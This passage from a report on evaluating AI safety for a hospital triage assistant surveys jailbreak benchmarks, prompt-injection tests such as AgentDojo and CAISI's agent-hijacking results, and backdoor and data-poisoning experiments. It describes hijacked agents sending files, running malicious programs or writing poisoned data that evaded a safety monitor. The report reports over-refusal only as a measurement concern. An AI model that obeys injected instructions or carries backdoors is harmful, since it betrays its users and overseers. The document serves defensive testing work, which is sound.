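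In one experiment, Niloy and Rahaman added a standing reminder to refuse harmful requests, and the attack success rate on Mistral 7B fell from 50% to 10% over 20 prompts. But they didn't measure how often the reminder made the model refuse harmless requests, so the result doesn't show whether the model became better at recognising harm or just more reluctant to answer anything. If the hospital added such a reminder, it would need to know whether nurses could still get answers about overdoses.

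### The first standard test sets

Early jailbreak researchers often chose their own requests and definition of success, so readers couldn't compare success rates across papers. Three test sets from 2024 addressed different parts of this problem.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench, a shared list of 510 harmful behaviours, and used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Patrick Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench, which also stores the attack prompts so that others can repeat a test exactly. Alexandra Souly and colleagues created StrongREJECT because many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced vague or useless answers. It scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is.

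*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate the leading models by March 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues responded by running 24 prominent models through the same five tests, including HarmBench and XSTest.

The older test sets no longer distinguish between the best models. Stanford AIMS Lab marks both JailbreakBench and XSTest as saturated. In Ubicloud's July 2026 tests, three of four models refused 96% to 99% of HarmBench's requests and resisted all of JailbreakBench's stored attacks.

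The sets are still useful for finding damage from fine-tuning. The clinical assistant in the previous section lost almost 30 points on HarmBench, and a drop that large is informative even on an old test. A high score is much less informative, because the base model's maker may have trained the model on the same requests.

### AILuminate with and without attack

AILuminate's jailbreak test puts the same 1,200 requests to a system twice, first plainly and then in disguise. The same judge labels both sets of answers, and the main result is the difference:

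resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Goel and colleagues tested 39 open-weight systems. The table gives the average results for four of the 12 categories, with the gap in percentage points. "Specialised advice" means unqualified advice on subjects such as health and law.

| Category | Safe answers, plain | Safe answers, under attack | Gap |
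|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised advice | 84.9% | 64.6% | 20.3 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9% | 58.7% | 15.2 |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |
| All 12 categories | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 |

Every system gave a smaller share of safe answers under attack than without one. A small drop can reflect a low starting point rather than resistance to attack. Sexual content had the smallest drop of all 12 categories because the systems already gave a low share of safe answers there without an attack, and it also had the lowest share under attack.

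Fine-tuning can also shrink the gap while making a model less safe. Suppose the triage system's base model gives safe answers to 90% of plain requests and 70% of disguised ones, and the fine-tuned model gives safe answers to 70% and 60%. The gap halves from 20 points to 10, but the fine-tuned model is less safe on both kinds of request. Goel and colleagues report both shares along with the gap, and a developer comparing two versions of a model should look at the shares first.

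The hospital can't look up its own base model in these results, because MLCommons withheld the names of the systems. It also withheld the attacks, so that nobody could misuse them or train a model to pass the test. Only the plain requests are public, so the hospital can repeat just the first half of the test. The systems came from the top 100 open models on a public chatbot ranking, so the results describe general models, not versions that a hospital or bank has fine-tuned.

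The MLCommons test uses single messages in English, and its developers consider its judge too error-prone for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons had planned a full version for early 2026 but still listed the test as a draft in June.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

*Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer combined measure, the Safety Index, on 1 December. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built the index from five tests. Four are its own versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench (which measures over-refusal). The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

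The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. A model therefore can't get the top score by refusing everything. But two models with the same score may have different faults, one too compliant and the other too cautious, so a hospital choosing between them would want to see both rates.

The index covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias, and those that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy. That makes scoring more consistent, but those subjects are likely to come up in a triage system.

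Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services and runs open models locally without safety filters, so a closed model may score higher partly because of its maker's filters. The unfiltered result is the relevant one for a hospital that downloads open weights, at least until it adds its own filters.

Other current results also come from general models. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get a model to help with chemical weapons, and in November 2026 put it at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models. The estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test. These figures are for some of the strongest closed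 models, so they are a poor guide to a small open model running on a hospital's computers.

### Seven smaller models compared

Niloy and Rahaman tested models closer to the hospital's likely choice. They gave seven open models 250 prompts each, 50 for each kind of attack. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic judge labelled fully or partly harmful. The last column includes only the fully harmful ones.

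| Model | Parameters | Plain | Role-play | Hypothetical | Override | Obfuscation | All | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 4 | 2 | 82 | 6 | 60 | 30.8 | 1.2 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 46 | 62 | 94 | 36 | 72 | 62.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 4 | 6 | 66 | 8 | 62 | 29.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 64 | 17.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0 | 6 | 26 | 0 | 60 | 18.4 | 0.4 |
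| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0 | 14 | 56 | 4 | 56 | 26.0 | 2.0 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 0 | 6 | 32 | 0 | 62 | 20.0 | 2.8 |
| All seven | | 7.7 | 14.0 | 53.4 | 8.0 | 62.3 | 29.1 | 2.6 |

The evidence here most strongly supports testing several kinds of attack. Llama 3.1 complied with none of the plain requests or overrides but with 60% of the obfuscated requests, so a tester who tried only the first two kinds would have found no failures.

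The rates themselves are much less certain. Most of the answers counted as successes were partial, with heavy warnings or missing details, and only 7.1% of the answers to obfuscated requests were fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked the judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models tested, so it also graded its own answers.

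Model size did not reliably predict resistance to jailbreaks. The rank correlation between parameter count and attack success rate was −0.64, where −1 would mean that every larger model had a lower success rate. This suggests that larger models are safer, but with only seven models the correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). It would have had to be about −0.75 or stronger to reach the usual threshold for significance. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of size.

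TELUS Digital, an IT services company with its own security benchmark, did find a strong link between model size and failure rate. Models with 10 billion parameters or fewer failed 86% of the time, and large models failed far less often. This is compatible with Niloy and Rahaman's finding, since six of their seven models have 10 billion parameters or fewer. Size may matter a lot when comparing a small model with a very large one but be little help in choosing among small models. For example, Mistral and Qwen2.5 both have about 7 billion parameters, but one had twice the attack success rate of the other.

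All seven were general models. The experiments in the previous section provide little evidence about how fine-tuning changes resistance to role-play or obfuscation, so the hospital would have to measure that itself.

### Adding cases for a particular field

A model's average score can hide very poor results on one subject. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the mean safety score across 20 general models was 95.7% for misinformation and only 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. A test that leaves out the weak subject will miss the problem, as could have happened with the credit-risk assistant's answers on fair lending.

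AILuminate's 12 categories include privacy and specialised advice but nothing specific to an emergency department. Medical requests are also hard to label, because the right answer often depends on who is asking and why. A nurse may need information that the system should not give to a patient at the tablet. Each test case therefore has to specify the user's role and reach the model by the same route as that user's normal messages.

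The hospital could begin by asking clinicians, a pharmacist and its privacy officer what the system must never help with. They would then write harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart, as in these examples.

| The system must not help with | Harmful request | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up patients without a reason | A clerk asks why a neighbour came in | A nurse asks about the earlier visits of a patient now in their care |
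| Obtaining medicines by deception | A user asks for help faking a complaint to get opioids | A nurse asks about the signs of opioid dependence |
| Self-harm | A patient at the tablet asks for help with an overdose | A nurse asks how urgent a reported overdose is |

A short list of questions for each case makes scoring more consistent. In FORTRESS, experts wrote four to seven questions per prompt to judge whether an answer was harmful. For the first case above, a judge might check whether the answer named a complaint, gave a date or confirmed that the neighbour had visited. A general judge that looks for violence or weapons could easily pass an answer that did all three.

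The tester then uses the same published kinds of attack on these requests as on the general ones. Some test cases should also follow the format of the triage notes. Native speakers should check any translations.

Sixty pairs, with each harmful request sent plainly and in four disguises, would give 300 harmful attempts and 60 harmless ones. The 300 attempts still cover only 60 harmful requests, so the results may not carry over to situations the staff didn't think of. The hospital should also withhold some of the pairs from the people who train the model. Otherwise they may adjust the training until the model passes those particular cases, and the hospital will have no fresh ones to check whether the improvement is real.

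## Testing against prompt injection

A jailbreak test needs a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. Testers of prompt injection can often check the system's actions instead, such as whether it sent a message or changed a record. They mostly test agents, systems in which a model carries out a task by calling tools such as an e-mail account or a database. The triage system is a simple agent, because it fetches records and letters before the model proposes an urgency level.

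### The parts of a test

An injection test needs a legitimate task, a place where the attacker's text enters, a goal for the attacker, and a check of what the system did.

The task is whatever the user wants done, and the tester has to know what a correct result looks like. The attacker's text has to be placed somewhere an attacker could really write, such as the tablet or a referral letter. The system also has to read that material during the task. If the text is in a letter that the system never opens, the attack fails and the tester learns nothing about the model.

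The attacker's goal should be a definite action. For example, OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). The goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then achieved all three on the real machine. Scoring these goals takes no judgement, because the price list and order records show whether each was met.

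In a simulated system, a short program can score each run by comparing the records before and after it. The program gives the same result every time, and an attacker can't sway it with injected instructions. If a language model judges the runs instead, an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *AgentDojo* (2024).

However, a program can only check what the system records in a fixed form. If the attacker wants the triage model to play down a symptom in the short reason it gives, a person has to read that reason to check whether the attack worked.

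### One referral letter

Suppose a patient arrives with a twisted ankle and a referral letter, and the hospital's clinicians have agreed that the right urgency level is 4. The tester prepares two copies of the letter, one unchanged and one with added instructions for the system to assign level 1. The tester runs the system once with each copy, keeping everything else the same, and a program reads the urgency field.

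If the field shows 4 after the run with the altered letter, and the system has done nothing else it shouldn't, the system has completed its task. If the field shows 1, the attacker has achieved their goal. If it shows 2, 3 or 5, the model got the level wrong, but the attacker did not achieve their goal.

Testers need the clean copy because models also make mistakes without an attack. If the model also gives this patient a 1 after reading the clean letter, the tester can't attribute the score to the injection. Some attack goals avoid this problem because the model would almost never meet them by accident. If a triage system e-mails a patient's record to an unknown address during an attack, the injection is clearly the cause.

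Referral letters also contain genuine requests. A family doctor may write that a patient needs to be seen today, and the model should weigh this as a medical opinion. The test set therefore needs clean letters with forceful but genuine requests. A model that ignores these requests is harder to hijack only because it is worse at triage, much as a model can resist jailbreaks by refusing harmless questions.

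The tester should also check whether the system is able to do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo, a public test of agents, checks this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the triage system cannot send e-mail, every attempt to make it leak a record by e-mail will fail. The system's design prevents the leak, which is good security, but the model might still obey the same instruction in a system that can send e-mail.

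### Why one figure is not enough

Debenedetti and colleagues report three figures, which they call benign utility, utility under attack and targeted attack success rate. In plainer terms:

task success without attack = tasks completed correctly ÷ all tasks, with no attack present

task success under attack = attacked cases where the system completes the task and does nothing the attacker wanted ÷ all attacked cases

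attack success rate = attacked cases where the attacker's goal is met ÷ all attacked cases

Suppose the hospital writes 50 patient cases and combines each with four attacker goals, which gives 200 attacked cases. It tests three versions of the triage system and gets these results.

| Version | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 (90%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
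| B | 15 of 50 (30%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| C | 45 of 50 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |

All three versions have the same attack success rate, but only version A is fit to use. Version B may resist attacks only because it can't follow any instructions. Version C works well on ordinary letters but usually gets the patient's level wrong when a letter contains an attack. In 114 of its 200 attacked cases, the attacker missed their goal but the patient still got the wrong result, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the department.

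For the same reason, when OpenAI trained models to withstand GPT-Red, it rewarded them for finishing the original task as well as for resisting the attack.

### AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo around four simulated settings, each filled with invented data that the agent can read and change through its tools. In the Workspace setting, for example, the agent has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. Some of the data contains placeholders where the tester can insert an attack.

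The designers paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. Workspace, for example, has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 security cases. The first version had 629 cases in all.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
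| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

User tasks take up to 18 tool calls. The attacker's goals take one to 20 steps and range from sending an ordinary e-mail to handing over a login code. For each user task, the designers also wrote out a correct sequence of tool calls. This shows which data the agent has to read, so testers can place the attack in that data.

The first results, from 2024, covered ten models. All completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and most scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate program to detect injections cut the success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. The review-summarising models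 described earlier showed the same pattern.

Those models are now old, and AgentDojo has changed. Its designers meant people to add tasks, attacks and defences, since a fixed set would soon go out of date. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports over 900 combinations. A test report that gives only "AgentDojo" and a percentage therefore leaves out which version and which attacks the tester used.

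Where the attack enters may also matter. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes an experiment with 13 models from six providers on all four AgentDojo settings. It used two attack surfaces to find out whether comparisons between models hold when the surface changes. The hospital faces the same question about its own system, where hostile text could arrive in a referral letter, an earlier record or a statement that a nurse copies in.

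None of AgentDojo's settings resembles an emergency department, so a good score there would be little evidence that a model resists prompt injection in triage. AgentDojo's structure is more useful to the hospital than its cases, because the hospital could add a fifth setting with invented patients, records and letters, and write its own tasks and goals for it.

### New attacks, repeated attempts and different goals

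The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how much an AgentDojo score can depend on the way testers use the benchmark. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

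CAISI's staff first spent several days fixing bugs in the test cases and adding more serious goals for the attacker. The agent frequently carried out the new goals, which included running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and e-mailing a deceptive link to everyone the user was due to meet.

The staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the Workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the testers had developed them only in Workspace.

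Both tests used the same model, so a report based on the older attacks alone would have made the agent look far safer than it was. The testers also held some tasks back, so the 81% can't be dismissed as the result of fitting the attacks to a few familiar tasks. The experiment covered only one model, which its maker has long since replaced, so its lasting finding is the size of the gap between the older and newer attacks.

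CAISI also separated its results by the attacker's goal. The mildest of the five goals was sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger, and the most elaborate was stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between goals. Attackers rarely managed to steal large amounts of data, which would do great damage. They often got the agent to run a malicious program, which is also dangerous because it can enable many further attacks.

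An average of this kind gives equal weight to a harmless e-mail and a ransom demand. The hospital would have the same problem if it averaged over attempts to change an urgency level and attempts to make the system add a polite phrase to its reason. It should report the rate for each goal separately and decide beforehand which goals matter most.

Finally, CAISI tried each attack 25 times instead of once, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had a 57% chance of working on each try, almost certainly all of them would have worked at least once in 25 tries. Since the average reached only 80%, some attacks hardly ever worked. Whether the hospital should count single or repeated attempts depends on how many tries the attacker gets. A patient at the tablet might get one or two before a nurse notices, while somebody who can send in letters under many names could try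 for months.

### What OpenAI published in 2026

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI gives separate scores for direct and indirect injection. It defines direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions, such as those from OpenAI or the application's developer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives Astra scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 99.79% against indirect injection. On 7 October, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-6 Sol, for paying ChatGPT users, and GPT-6 Luna, mainly for free ones. According to Bao Yilong (2026) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's card for the update gave Sol 99.99% against direct and 97.13% against indirect injection, and Luna 99.79% and 95.80%. These models were no longer OpenAI's latest by 17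 November, when it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, which is easier to compare than scores this close to 100%. The direct figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

| Model | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | 3.77% |
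| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October version | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna, October version | 0.21% | 4.20% |

Indirect injection is harder to resist than direct injection for all four models. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. This matters for any system that reads letters or e-mails from strangers.

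The attacks in these tests come from GPT-Red. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier public contest, where it found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models to resist injection. The scores therefore show how well a model resists the kind of attack it was trained on, and a different attacker might succeed more often.

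The same system card has some evidence of this. The testing company Gray Swan runs contests in which people try to hijack agents, and it tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from these contests. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of attempts explains only part of the difference between 8.5% and the 0.21% in OpenAI's own test. If each attempt succeeds 0.21% of the time, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is about 3% at most. The rest of the difference must come from the attacks, the scenarios or the set-up.

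OpenAI also tested "dots", agents built on GPT-6 Astra that work continuously and handle a user's e-mail. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 334 ordinary e-mails and 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attack e-mails succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red kept rewriting a single e-mail in response to what the dot did, and none of its 2,638 attempts succeeded.

This is impressive, but a third of the mail in the first test was hostile, which could make a model more cautious than it would be with an ordinary inbox. Human testers, who could impersonate colleagues and combine several routes of attack, found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information. OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask its user for permission, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it tested. At release, OpenAI was still working on other known weaknesses, which it judged acceptable because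 attackers typically needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

### Anthropic's results by setting

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from 2026, resisted prompt injection much better in some tasks than in others. According to SuperAlign, a website that summarised the system card, none of 200 attacks succeeded when the model worked in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. Attacks succeeded much more often when the same model operated a computer through its screen.

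| Setting | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | Off | 200 | None |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 1 | About 18% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 200 | Nearly 80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | On | 200 | Over 50% |

The first and third rows come from the same model weights, yet a reader would conclude from the first alone that the problem was solved and from the third alone that the model was useless. An agent that works through a screen reads whatever the screen shows, including text from strangers, and the attacks in that setting were adaptive, so the testers could adjust them to the model. The last row is the most worrying because a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not with the safeguards on.

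A public challenge gave a better result for the same model. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, describes an e-mail assistant that ran on Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying instructions in e-mails. About 6,000 attempts to get it to reveal a secret all failed. Willison takes this as a sign that the companies' training is working, but still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. The challenge tested only one goal and one route of attack, so even this many failures are limited evidence of the model's general resistance.

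### Why the companies' figures can't be ranked

OpenAI's 2.87% and Anthropic's 18% come from different tests, so they don't show that OpenAI's model is about six times as safe. OpenAI's figure is an average over single attempts by its own automated attacker in its own scenarios. Anthropic's comes from different attacks on an agent that works through a screen, which seems to be an especially exposed setting. Each company also chose its own goals, definitions of success and safeguards. Changing any one of these can move a rate by more than the gap between the two companies' figures. In CAISI's tests, for example, the rate jumped from 11% to 81% on an unchanged model.

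OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, because its datasets and grading methods change. TechRepublic reported an indirect attack success rate of 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna in August, and the October figure for GPT-6 Luna was 4.20%. By these figures, the newer model looks easier to hijack, but OpenAI had reported in September that GPT-6 Luna was substantially more robust than its predecessor. The attacks may have become stronger between the two cards, or the October version of the model may have differed from the September one. The safest comparisons are between models in the same test, such as the fall from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra.

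To rank models fairly, one tester would have to run the same attacks on all of them, with the same tools, safeguards and number of attempts. Public contests come closer to this than system cards do. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws on one such contest, which CAISI studied with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies.

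### What a developer can take from them

The hospital can't download GPT-6 or Claude, so none of these scores describes its own base model. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model through its maker's service is only slightly better off, because the score in the system card describes the model before that company's training. Fine-tuning can greatly increase or reduce injection resistance, as the experiment with cybersecurity data showed.

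Fine-tuning like the hospital's could erode a model's learned resistance to injection. That resistance is a trained habit of telling the user's instructions apart from instructions in other material. The hospital's training examples reward the model for picking up everything in a referral letter that bears on urgency, but none penalises it for obeying a sentence it should have ignored.

The system cards also leave out the software that connects a model to its tools, which each developer builds or chooses. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes two flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026. An injection could run unauthorised code on the machine because of the way the framework turned the model's output into tool calls. The flaws were in the framework, so testing the model alone would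 have missed them.

The hospital can borrow the method. It can run its own letters, clean and altered, through the complete triage system, first with the base model and then with the fine-tuned one, and report all three figures for each goal and each route. If fine-tuning raises task success without attack from 70% to 90% but also raises the attack success rate from 3% to 12%, the model is better at triage but easier to hijack. The hospital might keep it and limit what a hijacked system could do, for example by removing its ability to send messages outside the hospital. It should also repeat the test whenever it gives the system a new tool, since each tool adds actions that an attacker could try to trigger.

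## Testing for poisoned training data

Jailbreaks and prompt injections happen while a system is in use, so a tester can send one and look at the result. Poisoning happens earlier, during training, and a poisoned model may answer every ordinary question correctly. Developers use the term "poisoning test" for three activities that need different materials and produce different results.

| Activity | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss |
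|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the data before training | The training examples and records of where they came from | A list of suspect examples and sources | Poison that looks like ordinary data, and anything already in the base model |
| Training trial models on deliberately contaminated data | The developer's own data and training set-up, plus known poison | The number of poisoned examples at which an attack starts to work | Attacks that nobody tried, and any poison in the real data |
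| Searching the finished model for backdoors | The model's weights and, for some methods, the training data or base model | Suspected triggers or a risk score | Backdoors of a kind that the method doesn't look for |

The hospital can train trial models and find that its set-up tolerates 50 altered records without learning whether anyone has altered the real archive. Checking the archive and finding nothing wrong tells it nothing about the base model it downloaded. If a report contains only "poisoning test passed", readers can't tell which of these two tests the hospital ran.

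### Why ordinary test questions miss a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that learns to answer factual questions correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoned training examples then teach it to agree with the user whenever a certain phrase precedes the question. Its accuracy on questions without the phrase stays at about 88%, so the model looks normal to a tester who doesn't know the phrase.

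Suppose an attacker has poisoned the hospital's archive so that one phrase in the arrival notes makes the model assign a 4. The hospital tests the model on 3,000 past visits, none of which contains the phrase, and finds nothing suspicious. If a share p of ordinary notes set off the fault, the chance that n random notes would all miss it is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 3,000 notes, the hospital can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 notes of the kind it tested. But the attacker can put the phrase in any note and get a 4 nearly every time, however rare the phrase is in ordinary notes.

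Guessing the trigger phrase is impractical if the tester has no clues. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the vocabularies of modern models often exceed 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² five-token sequences, and a tester who tried a million per second would need about a billion years to try them all.

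A tester doesn't always have to guess a backdoor's exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of the trigger is often enough. In their smallest model, a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed more of the trigger. If the trigger is a theme or a style of writing, there may be no fixed phrase to guess.

General ability tests are little better at revealing poisoned data. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models and compared them with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. The backdoored models' average score on four ability tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' average. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, moved by up to 10% for some backdoors. That change could be a warning sign, but a hospital with a poisoned archive has no clean version of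 its model to compare it with.

### Checking the data and its origin

A provenance check establishes where each part of the training data came from, who could change it, and whether anyone did. In the triage archive, the final urgency level matters most because the model learns to predict it. The hospital can compare the levels in its training file with those in the original patient records and look up any that somebody changed after the visit ended. It should also list the text that outsiders wrote, such as referral letters and patients' statements. The hospital can use these records again when it addresses the poisoning clauses of the draft European standard.

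Once the hospital has approved the training file, it can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. If the hospital computes the code again just before training and the two match, the file is the one it approved. The check doesn't detect poison that was already in the file at approval. Good records don't show that the content is safe either, because a real patient could have written the hostile text at a real visit.

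Developers who buy training data also risk getting poisoned data from their suppliers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to plant text on the public web.

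Reading a sample of the data is of limited help. Suppose an archive of 100,000 visits contains 250 poisoned ones and a reviewer reads 500 visits at random. The sample will include 1.25 poisoned visits on average, with a 29% chance of including none. The reviewer also has to recognise a poisoned visit, and a 4 that should have been a 2 can look like a doctor's judgement. China sets sampling thresholds for training data, but meeting a threshold doesn't show that the data is clean if reviewers can't recognise the poison.

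Automatic screening has the same weakness, because a filter that reads one example at a time only finds examples that look harmful by themselves. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) collects eight published attacks that basic content moderation of the training data didn't detect. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues had a Claude model write training data to make a small research model misbehave. After enough practice against a safety monitor, the Claude model wrote data that passed the monitor and still made the small model misbehave.

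Few attackers would be able to test poisoned examples against a hospital's own filter, but a clean screening result still mainly rules out careless or obvious poisoning. Screening is worth doing because it can catch such poisoning, and because a bad example is much easier to remove before training than after.

### Training trial models on contaminated data

In the second activity, the developer makes several copies of the training data and adds a different, known number of poisoned examples to each. They then train a separate model on each copy and measure the attack success rate with and without the trigger. The developer must isolate the trial models from the real system and should delete them afterwards. The results form a curve showing how much poison the training set-up tolerates for that attack.

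Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more training text, as developers normally do. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise.

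The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model.

The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model predicts less well. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The successful attacks raised it by over 200, so the result doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

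That experiment tested pre-training, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the hospital's case. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard ability tests as models trained without poisoned data.

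A developer should set the limit on poisoned examples as a number instead of a percentage. A limit of 0.1% allows 10 poisoned records in an archive of 10,000, but 1,000 in an archive of a million. A larger archive also tends to have more contributors, which gives an attacker more opportunities to insert poisoned records.

The figure of 250 comes from tests of one simple behaviour and is not a general safety limit. More complicated behaviour might need more documents. Souly and colleagues tried nothing between 100 and 250 documents in their main experiment. They cite a 2023 study in which Alexander Wan and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples to make a different kind of model treat chosen phrases as negative. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive a maker's full safety training.

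### Different models, different results

The results of a trial on one model may not hold for another. The table shows the strongest backdoor that Hughes and colleagues trained for each combination of model and goal. The first number is the percentage of attempts that succeeded with the trigger, and the second is the percentage without it.

| Model | Answer harmful requests | Label harmful requests as safe | Write in a negative tone | Be negative about one named person |
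|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 / 11 | 100 / 13 | 83 / 2 | 95 / 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 85 / 1 | 63 / 0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 5 / 2 | 92 / 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 / 23 | 15 / 1 | 71 / 1 | 97 / 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79 / 45 | 70 / 0 | 75 / 3 | 55 / 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 / 0 | 96 / 8 | 8 / 1 | 100 / 0 |

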